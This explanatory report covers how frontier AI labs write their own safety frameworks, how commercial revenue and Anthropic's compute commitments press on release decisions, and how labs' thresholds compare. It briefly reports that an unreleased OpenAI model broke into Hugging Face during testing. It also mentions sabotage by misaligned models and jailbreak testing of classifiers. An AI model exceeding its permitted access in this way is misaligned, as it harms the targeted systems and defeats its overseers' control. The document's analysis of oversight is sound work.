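# Frontier AI labs funded by commercial revenue and governed by their own safety frameworks

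## What a safety framework is and why a lab would write its own

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples, and Meta and xAI compete with them. Their models are general-purpose, so one model can write software, answer questions about medicine or law, and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Several of these labs fund their work by selling access to the models. They also limit themselves with a safety framework, a set of rules that each lab writes and publishes for identifying, reducing and making decisions about catastrophic risks from its models.

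"Catastrophic" has a fairly narrow meaning here. When Anthropic (2023) announced its first framework, it said the rules concerned large-scale devastation that a model causes directly, either because terrorists or states misuse it or because it acts on its own against its designers' intent. Bills in US states define it as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. Everyday harms such as bad advice or biased answers mostly fall outside this definition.

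Knowing how a model is made helps show where such rules apply. A model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. In initial training, the developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through the network on thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the weights until the network predicts the data well. In post-training, the developer then refines the model for particular tasks and teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that gains in capability increasingly come from post-training and from letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer.

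A finished model is a file of weights. A lab can keep the file on its own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. Keeping the weights private lets the lab watch for misuse, tighten its filters and withdraw the model later, none of which it can do after publishing them.

All of these stages use computing power, and so does every answer the model gives to a customer. Labs also have to keep spending, because competitors keep releasing better models and a lab that stops training soon has little to sell. AI developers have announced data centre investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. Grants and donations do not reach that scale. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division can draw on a parent company's other businesses, while Anthropic and OpenAI depend on customers and on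 investors who expect future revenue from customers. A lab therefore starts to recover what it has spent when it releases a model.

### The if-then commitment, step by step

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, in which a lab promises that if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, the lab will have certain protections in place or will stop. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. His *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, works through the example of a model that helps someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Few people have the expertise to produce a known biological agent, and fewer still would want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would give that expertise to anyone with access to it.

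The lab starts by describing the ability that worries it, which is called the capability threshold. In Karnofsky's version, a model crosses the threshold if its back-and-forth advice can give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing the weapon. In his notes, the person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep relevant expertise, and "substantial" might mean a chance above 10 percent. These details can decide whether a model crosses the threshold, because the same model may help a beginner a lot but add little to what a trained biologist can do.

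The next step is to test the model. The most direct test would give a group of novices a laboratory, basic equipment and the model, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run this test, because success would mean a real weapon, so testers use substitutes. They can set laboratory tasks that pose the same difficulties but use a harmless organism, or pair novices with a human expert and turn the transcripts into questions for the model. The most common method in 2024 was much simpler. Testers gave the model written questions in biology and chemistry that were easier than the real job. A model that does badly on these questions is unlikely to give good advice on making a weapon. A good score is weaker evidence that the model could help, because answering exam questions is very different from guiding somebody through months of laboratory work.

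Testers can also miss an ability that a model has, because it may fail under one prompt and succeed with a better prompt, further training or extra tools. Karnofsky proposes having skilled people try hard to get the best performance out of the model, and leaving a buffer so that the lab acts when the model seems close to the threshold, before there is proof that it has crossed it.

If the model is at or near the threshold, the lab must put in place the safeguards it promised, which are measures to reduce the model's risk. In this example, they need to protect against both misuse and theft. To prevent misuse, the lab must reliably keep a determined user from getting the advice. It can train the model to refuse, run a second AI system that monitors conversations, or try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. A red team then tests these protections by trying to break them. To prevent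 theft, the lab must guard the weights well enough that a terrorist group is very unlikely to obtain them. Anyone who holds the weights can undo the refusal training, and even a perfect filter on the lab's servers can't block requests to a stolen copy.

If protections against both misuse and theft are in place, the lab may release the model. Without them, under Karnofsky's version, it may neither deploy nor store the model, which in practice means pausing development once warning signs appear. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) treats the two failures separately. A lab that cannot prevent misuse must not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If the lab cannot prevent theft, it must secure the weights as well as it can and build no further models with that ability until its security improves.

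This kind of commitment appeals partly because people who disagree about AI can all accept it. Those who expect dangerous models soon will expect it to take effect soon, while those who think the danger is remote will expect it to require little beyond testing. It also gives a lab's security and safeguards teams a target to reach before a dangerous model exists. The method suits sudden, severe harms better than harms that build up through many small incidents. As Karnofsky concedes, testers will probably never be able to completely rule out that a model has the ability they are testing for.

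### Where the frameworks came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, consulted several parties about safety frameworks during 2023. Anthropic was the first company to publish one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023, a week before METR posted its own account of the idea. The policy defined ascending AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the policy's most notable feature as a commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever the company's ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures.

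OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a "beta" version of its Preparedness Framework, under which it would grade models as low, medium, high or critical in four risk categories. OpenAI would deploy a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and would continue developing it only if it scored high or below. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, with thresholds it called Critical Capability Levels. Under that first version, the company would choose the protections for each level case by case.

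The practice spread beyond these three the same month. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, had agreed to voluntary commitments. Each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them. According to the UK Government, the companies promised that in extreme cases they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

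AGORA's unofficial copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments. Companies are expected to set the thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". They may also withhold information from the public if disclosure would reveal sensitive commercial details out of proportion to the benefit.

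Four more companies signed later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six signatories that had published nothing, including Mistral and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on its devices.

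These gaps remained in mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine large developers, found no published framework at Zhipu (now Z.ai), Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. The figure of twelve is also generous, because METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the documents and conditions for halting development in only eight. Cohere's framework deals largely with matters such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs.

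### Why the companies wrote the rules themselves

In September 2023, AI labs had almost no law to follow. The European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, and no US statute required a lab to test a model for dangerous abilities or to hold it back if the tests went badly. California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have imposed such duties and required developers to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, the first US state law aimed at catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that SB 53 filled a gap left by Congress.

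Legislators who wanted to act also had the problem that most of the people who understood the models worked for the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason why SB 53 leaves developers to design their own risk practices and has government bodies check their claims. Testing for catastrophic abilities was also very new, and nobody knew which tests would be informative. A company can try a rule and replace it within months if it doesn't work, which is much harder to do with a statute. METR presented the first policies as practice for later regulation, not as a substitute for it.

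The labs that wrote the early frameworks also hoped that others would copy them. Protecting one lab's model against misuse adds only limited safety if a rival sells a model that gives the same dangerous help without safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes this as a coordination problem that the companies themselves acknowledge. Anthropic wrote that it wanted its approach to be "exportable" and to offer an example for other companies' policies. Labs also have a more self-interested motive. CSIS observes that industry prefers flexible frameworks, which let each company keep making decisions that suit its own products and business model.

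The hope that these frameworks would be copied has partly come true. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on safety frameworks, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records. CSIS found that the most burdensome proposals failed while those closer to existing industry practice became law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, but they still choose most of what it contains, including where the thresholds lie.

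The central problem with this arrangement is that the company that earns money from a release also writes the rule for it, runs the test, decides whether to release, and may amend the rule. In the weapon example, the lab's own staff decide how skilled the imagined novice is, when they have tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, and whether the filters are good enough. If the answer is inconvenient, the lab can change the threshold before the next model. This can go wrong even if everyone acts in good faith, because each step involves judgment under uncertainty and the people making those judgments work for a company that needs the launch.

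In 2024, for example, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own safety policy and reported that it had finished one round of tests three days past the policy's three-month limit. It judged the risk minimal and extended the limit to six months, saying this would avoid rushed and poorer testing. The reason is sensible, and the public knows about the delay because Anthropic disclosed it, but the same company set the deadline, missed it, assessed the consequences and changed it.

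The people who designed these commitments expected such problems. METR wrote in 2023 that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks. It asked that outsiders be able to verify whether a lab was following its policy, and that labs not change their policies "in a rushed or opaque way". Karnofsky warned against expecting voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and he wanted regulation stricter than developers would choose for themselves. By comparison, drug companies also run trials of their own products, but a regulator decides whether a drug goes on sale.

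Anthropic and OpenAI both operate as public benefit corporations, companies that the law requires to balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. This gives their directors somewhat more room to turn down revenue for the sake of safety, though they still oversee a company with a commercial interest in launching its models.

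## What commercial revenue pays for and what a delay costs

The usual defence of selling frontier models is that researchers need the most capable models to learn how they fail, and training one takes more money than donors will give. In 2025 Anthropic spent 160 percent of its revenue on compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run its models, so investors had to cover more than a third of that spending. In the first half of 2026 compute took only 55 percent of its $16.3 billion revenue, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen to raise money through sales, though the lab Safe Superintelligence has raised funds without a product.

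The defence also rests on an argument by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a successful and careful lab makes its rivals more careful, which he calls the "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes several ways this can happen. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Good practice attracts good staff, so competitors copy it to keep hiring, and published risk analyses help the public oversee the whole industry. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so.

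This is an anecdote from an interested party, and he doesn't name a specific practice. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 is better evidence, although METR and the Seoul summit were also encouraging labs to adopt them. A lab also gives up little by publishing a framework. It gives up much more by holding back a finished model, and it's less clear that rivals would copy that.

The main objection is that a leading lab speeds up everyone else. A stronger model gives competitors a target and shows investors that more spending buys more ability. Competitors then launch sooner, which leaves every lab less time for testing. Amodei accepts much of this. He writes that the race to the top works best for the company in front, "but being ahead also accelerates the field", and calls this a real tension that Anthropic has handled imperfectly. In a footnote he adds that a lab that isn't leading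 still has some influence. If a close second can influence its rivals nearly as well, there is little safety reason to be first.

Amodei believes that Anthropic's record supports its strategy, but nobody can check this, because it would require comparing today's industry with one in which Anthropic never existed. The company's plans also give the objection some support. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about the AI industry, finds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A company that believes this has a strong reason to hurry, whatever it thinks about the risks. Amodei now wants governments and companies to limit the pace together, but on Mowshowitz's reading Anthropic will not slow down alone.

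### What Anthropic earns and what it owes

Anthropic published detailed accounts for the first time on 26 October 2026, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a US company must file before selling shares to the public. An amendment on 2 November added the third quarter. The table combines figures from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

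| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | about 144% | about 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, from $1.38 billion in the third quarter of 2025. The adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and some charitable charges. Anthropic attributes the operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it reflects the rising value of notes that convert into shares rather than cash spent. Slightly lower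 figures of $16.8 billion in revenue and 45 percent growth had circulated before the amendment.

Anthropic also had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including short-term investments and an unused credit line. In its November IPO, shares sold at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion and raised $81 billion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). Most of that money goes to the company, and a small part goes to existing shareholders who sold shares.

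But Anthropic also has compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for computing capacity in future years. Published totals differ by a factor of two because they count different contracts at different dates. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases of compute and infrastructure, a figure taken from the October prospectus. Mowshowitz used a broader count and got roughly $800 billion. Global Data Center Hub lists the main parts. At the end of June Anthropic had about $265.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchases and $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, and it later added about $245 billion of minimum obligations. These add up to $832 billion, but the categories overlap, so the sum is only a rough check.

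In its November amendments, the company reported its own total for purchases and leases together, first as $895.4 billion and then, on 10 November, as $900.9 billion. Two older totals are still in circulation. One is $518 billion over a decade with six partners, from a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September and that KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* covers. The other is from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). For most purposes $900.9 billion is the best figure to use, because it is the most recent and includes both purchases and leases.

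The payments stretch over almost two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives $70.7 billion as due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. Some of this may never come due, because about $213.8 billion of a slightly earlier total of $895.4 billion belongs to contracts with termination rights or unmet starting conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The total also leaves out a further $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements that fix no dollar amount.

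OpenAI is harder to assess because it has put off its listing, probably until 2027 (Barmann, 2026, *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*), so it has no public prospectus to compare with Anthropic's. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), put the two labs' combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July. Anthropic's revenue in the second and third quarters corresponds to annual rates of about $46 billion and $68 billion, which would leave OpenAI with between $32 billion and $54 billion. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. If that still holds, OpenAI has committed to more than Anthropic on less revenue, but the figure is a year old and it is unclear how much of it was firm.

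### An illustrative delay

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose Anthropic has a new model ready at the start of a quarter, its tests give an unclear answer, and it holds the model back for three months. Suppose also that revenue would have kept growing at the latest rate with the launch and stays flat without it. The revenue it forgoes is last quarter's revenue multiplied by the growth rate:

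$16.96 billion × 0.467 ≈ $7.9 billion

The preliminary figures of $16.8 billion and 45 percent give about $7.6 billion. Either way, each week of delay costs about $600 million.

The final cost depends on what customers do after the delay. If they wait and then buy as much as they would have otherwise, revenue returns to its old path and the loss stops at $7.9 billion. If growth resumes from the lower base, the company stays a quarter behind. It would then earn $24.9 billion in the following quarter instead of $36.5 billion, losing another $11.6 billion.

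These assumptions probably overstate the cost. The lab would keep selling its existing models and some customers would find new uses for them, so revenue might well keep rising. Growth had also dropped from 144 to 47 percent in a single quarter and may drop again. The lab would also lose less profit than revenue, because serving customers uses compute. But much of that compute is under contract, so the lab's costs would fall by less than its revenue.

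Commitments of $900.9 billion equal about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The October figures, $800 billion in commitments and $16.8 billion in quarterly revenue, give about 12. These ratios compare one year's revenue with bills that run to 2045, so comparing a single year of each is more informative. The $70.7 billion due within twelve months is slightly more than the $68 billion Anthropic would earn in a year if revenue stopped growing now. Anthropic could easily absorb one quarter without growth, but a full year without growth would mean paying for these contracts and everything else partly out of savings.

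### How the pressure reaches a release decision

Forgone sales are the easiest cost of a delay to see, because a finance department can estimate them week by week. The benefit of waiting is a smaller chance of a disaster that may never have happened anyway. Managers who weigh the two will have a precise number only for the lost sales.

Fixed obligations make a long delay harder. Some of Anthropic's contracts are take-or-pay, so it owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. Under these terms it owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, though it pays only as each supplier delivers the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Some power and data centre contracts run for 20 years and pass on fuel costs without a cap. The commitments through 2030 average about $106 billion a year,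 more than one and a half times Anthropic's current annualised revenue. The company can therefore meet them out of income only if it keeps growing.

A lab could have more freedom to pause if it rented capacity that it could give up. inter.capital's *meet the father of claude*, a profile on an investment site, describes Anthropic's deal of this kind with SpaceX, which costs $1.25 billion a month and lets either side exit with 90 days' notice. Flexible capacity tends to be expensive, though, and short-term compute helped turn an operating profit into a loss in the third quarter. Anthropic plans to replace it with cheaper long-term capacity as its own dedicated sites open. This makes good financial sense, but a pause would then save the company less money.

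Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts the company's long-term obligations with its customers' freedom to leave at any time. About 79 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from services that charge by use, so a customer can move work to another lab's model without cancelling anything. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, partly because users disliked several of its Claude Opus models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts also reduced revenue growth by about $600 million, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Falling behind for a few months evidently slowed the company's growth without driving its customers away, which suggests that a lab can survive a short delay.

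Anthropic, like many technology firms, pays its staff partly in shares, so the people who make and test its models own part of the company. The listing gave those shares a public price, and on 19 November they opened at $111.50, 34 percent above the offer price (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). An employee whose shares were worth $1 million at the offer price was then $340,000 richer on paper. A safety researcher who reports a bad test result may be reducing her own wealth and that of her colleagues. This need not make anyone dishonest, but it could influence how hard people argue over a borderline result. Some staff joined for the mission and might leave if the lab visibly broke its promises, so employees can also push the lab toward caution.

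Outside shareholders have paid a price that makes sense only if revenue rises a great deal. The offer valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Will Hobbs, an investment chief quoted by Krudy, found the opening valuation "too rich for our tastes". *Anthropic forges ahead with its IPO even as AI fears mount* (Condon, 2026) describes a nervous mood around the listing, with financing costs rising and investors afraid of a bubble. New shareholders have few formal means of forcing a launch, because the founders and a trust choose the board. But they can sell their shares, and a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and pay staff. One clear benefit of the listing is that Anthropic must now warn investors about its own safety rules. In the November amendment, it warns that it may "imminently" reach a threshold in its Responsible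 Scaling Policy for dramatically faster progress due to AI. Investors who have read such a warning have less reason to feel cheated if the rule later costs them money.

Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its investors. Amazon invested $8.0 billion through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, provides a credit facility that opens as it delivers compute, and holds an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a capefearadvisors analysis based on the suppliers' own filings. The inter.capital profile reports a larger deal in April 2026, in which Amazon promised up to $25 billion of new equity, most of it tied to milestones, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. If Anthropic's growth stalled, Amazon could lose on both its shares and its sales of computing. Such partners have little formal say, because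 "strategic business partners" are the main holders of a class of shares without votes, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But Anthropic can't train or serve its models without their data centres, so it has to care what they want.

### What makes it possible to wait

Anthropic could pay for a delay like the one in the example. The $146.6 billion it had available in September is more than 18 times the $7.9 billion at stake, and the share sale has since added to it. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans its purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay its bills if demand disappoints. He also described the opposite risk, that a lab with too little capacity loses customers to competitors. Planning for the 10th percentile leaves a sensible margin for a weak market.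 That margin would also cover a deliberate pause, provided the two did not coincide and the forecast was not too optimistic.

Anthropic also depends less on new investors now. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion by October and still held $131 billion, and it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. It no longer has to raise money every few months, so it doesn't need a steady supply of impressive launches to show investors. But Mowshowitz expects it to need more compute than it has contracted for, and if it does, it may come to depend more on investors again.

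Large business customers give a lab another reason to test carefully. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the past year, and about 250 brought in more than $10 million. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Companies that build a model into their own products lose money when it fails, so they have good reason to prefer a tested release to an early one. But they mostly care about errors, outages and leaks of their data. The risk that a model could help a stranger make a biological weapon does not affect their own use of it, and they are unlikely to pay extra for a lab that has tested for that risk.

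### Whether Anthropic has given up revenue for its mission

Amodei claims that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. The best-documented case is its dispute with the US Department of Defense. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can exclude its products from defence work. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). A California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August, according to the law firm Herbert Smith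 Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026).

Anthropic could have avoided this by dropping its conditions, so the case shows that it will lose business over a principle. The direct loss was small. The agreement Anthropic announced with the department in July 2025 was worth up to $200 million over two years, a little over 1 percent of what the company earned in the third quarter of 2026. The designation could cost much more if defence contractors drop Claude as well, but Anthropic did not choose that loss and is fighting the designation in court. Its stand may also have won some goodwill among recruits and other customers.

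The dispute also concerned what one customer could do with models that were already on sale. Delaying a launch under a safety framework would be a much larger sacrifice because it would affect every customer and give rivals an opportunity. So the Pentagon case is only weak evidence that Anthropic would delay a launch.

Critics point to cases where Anthropic seems less willing to pay for safety. Mowshowitz complains that its prospectus downplays the danger of AI and the company's readiness to bear real costs to reduce it, so that Anthropic sounds as much as possible like a normal company. Documents written to sell shares tend to read that way, and a company can be more cautious in practice than it sounds to investors. He also observes that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does. That is harder to explain away, because caution would cost Anthropic the most if it slowed down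 alone.

Customers that Anthropic had flagged accounted for 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, according to EconoTimes's report on the prospectus, and the company warned that stricter enforcement may slow its growth. If the same share applied to the third quarter, those customers brought in between $850 million and $1.2 billion in three months, several times the ceiling of the Pentagon agreement. The amount of that revenue Anthropic turns away will be a better test of Amodei's claim than the Pentagon dispute, although outsiders will find it harder to follow.

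## What the frameworks promise and what they leave open

Safety frameworks are meant to ensure that a lab that can afford to wait actually does, but they differ considerably in what they require a company to do once a model becomes dangerous.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025, and OpenAI plans to replace it. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company announced in August 2026 that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI does not appear to have published the replacement yet. Both companies keep separate documents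 for their legal duties, but OpenAI (2026) wrote in May 2026 that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The table compares these two texts with frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published in 2025. Labs revise these documents often, so anyone relying on the last three rows should check for a later version first. A "misaligned" model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

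| Lab and text | Thresholds | Required safeguards | Promise to stop | Exceptions and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Help with known or novel chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned models; automated AI research | ASL-3 protections against weapons misuse; reports on sabotage risk; security, monitoring and alignment work for automated research | Only if it has a clear lead, or if all close rivals have strong safety measures | Duty ends when the lead does; marginal risk can help justify going on |
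| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, during development too | Halts development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards | May lower requirements if a rival goes ahead without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Critical Capability Levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research; exploratory levels for misalignment | Security matched to each level; a written case for safety | No general release until an internal body accepts the case; may put development on hold | Treats some protections as advice that works only if the whole industry follows it |
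| Meta, February 2025 | "High" and "critical" risk from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons | Measures that bring the risk down to "moderate" before release | No release at high; no further development at critical | Critical covers only models that "uniquely" enable a catastrophe |
| xAI, August 2025 | Limits on test scores for answering restricted requests and for dishonesty | Refusal training and filters | May shut a system down temporarily in an emergency | Scores reflect behaviour with safeguards on, so they can hide what the model is able to do |

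A lab's choice of thresholds can matter as much as the protections attached to them. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the same ability would not by itself trigger anything under its framework. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, note that Anthropic dropped its references to cyber operations and to radiological and nuclear weapons in February 2026 without explanation. They suggest that the company may now consider these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

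A threshold also needs a point of comparison, because a model "helps" somebody only relative to what they could do without it. OpenAI judges whether its models help novices make known weapons by comparing them with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. These baselines stay fixed when a competitor releases something dangerous. Because Meta's threshold uses the word "uniquely", however, a Meta model might no longer count as critical once another company had released an equally dangerous model that enabled the same attack.

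### Anthropic's own plans and its advice to the industry

Anthropic lists two sets of protections for each threshold. The first is its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever other companies do. The second is its recommendations for the whole industry, about which it writes, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two sets differ more as the models become more dangerous.

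Anthropic's plans for its own models are close to its recommendations for the industry on known chemical and biological weapons. The threshold covers models that significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, vetting for users who need exemptions, payments to outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and security controls on the weights. It recommends that every frontier lab make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

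A model crosses the threshold for novel weapons if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit, and so develop a weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at Level 4 on a scale from the think tank RAND, but does not promise to reach that level alone. Williams and Freund describe Level 4 as protection against theft by state-level adversaries.

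Anthropic's plan for misaligned models in high-stakes settings is to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall risk in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. Anthropic thinks other labs should make a strong argument that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. It expects to meet that standard itself but, again, does not guarantee it.

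The last threshold, automated research and development, has two routes. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, when automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means getting two years of ordinary progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a lab uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient, so that its effective scale grows ninefold. Two such years multiply to:

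9 × 9 = 81

A doubled pace would therefore mean growth of about 81 times in one year. Since July 2026, Anthropic has not counted cases where AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes. If progress would have halved without AI tools but the tools keep it steady, the threshold isn't met, however much the lab depends on them.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a stock market filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that the company based this decision on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, and that the day before it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) by the testing organisation METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible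 that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Under the original if-then design, a lab that crossed a threshold without adequate protections would have to stop. Anthropic's plan for this threshold does not include stopping. The company will pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, systematically assess its models' alignment, improve its testing for jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), and report on all of this with outside review. It recommends much more for the industry, saying that a lab should be able to resist theft by top-tier states that are not bound by any credible safety regime, and should prevent even its own chief executive from getting round the rules on internal use. These standards are demanding for any company, and by recommending them Anthropic in effect admits that its own plan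 may fall short of what the danger requires.

### Goals without a penalty

Anthropic publishes many of its plans in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It describes them as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and promises to grade its own progress openly. Anthropic may change the goals, but it says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal easier simply because it cannot meet it.

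Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives an example. In February 2026 the company set a goal of matching the combined ability of all its bug bounty participants to find jailbreaks. The goal covered only the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons, and the deadline was 1 January 2027. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, because this was a research problem. It built an automated system, compared it with bounties run between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October.

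This is a good goal because it has a date and a comparison that could have gone badly. A team working toward it can ask for staff and computing power, and colleagues will notice if the team fails. Anthropic met the goal about a month before announcing that it had crossed the automated-research threshold, the point at which its plan calls for much the same ability. But Anthropic also chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result, and nothing would have prevented it from launching a model if it had missed the goal.

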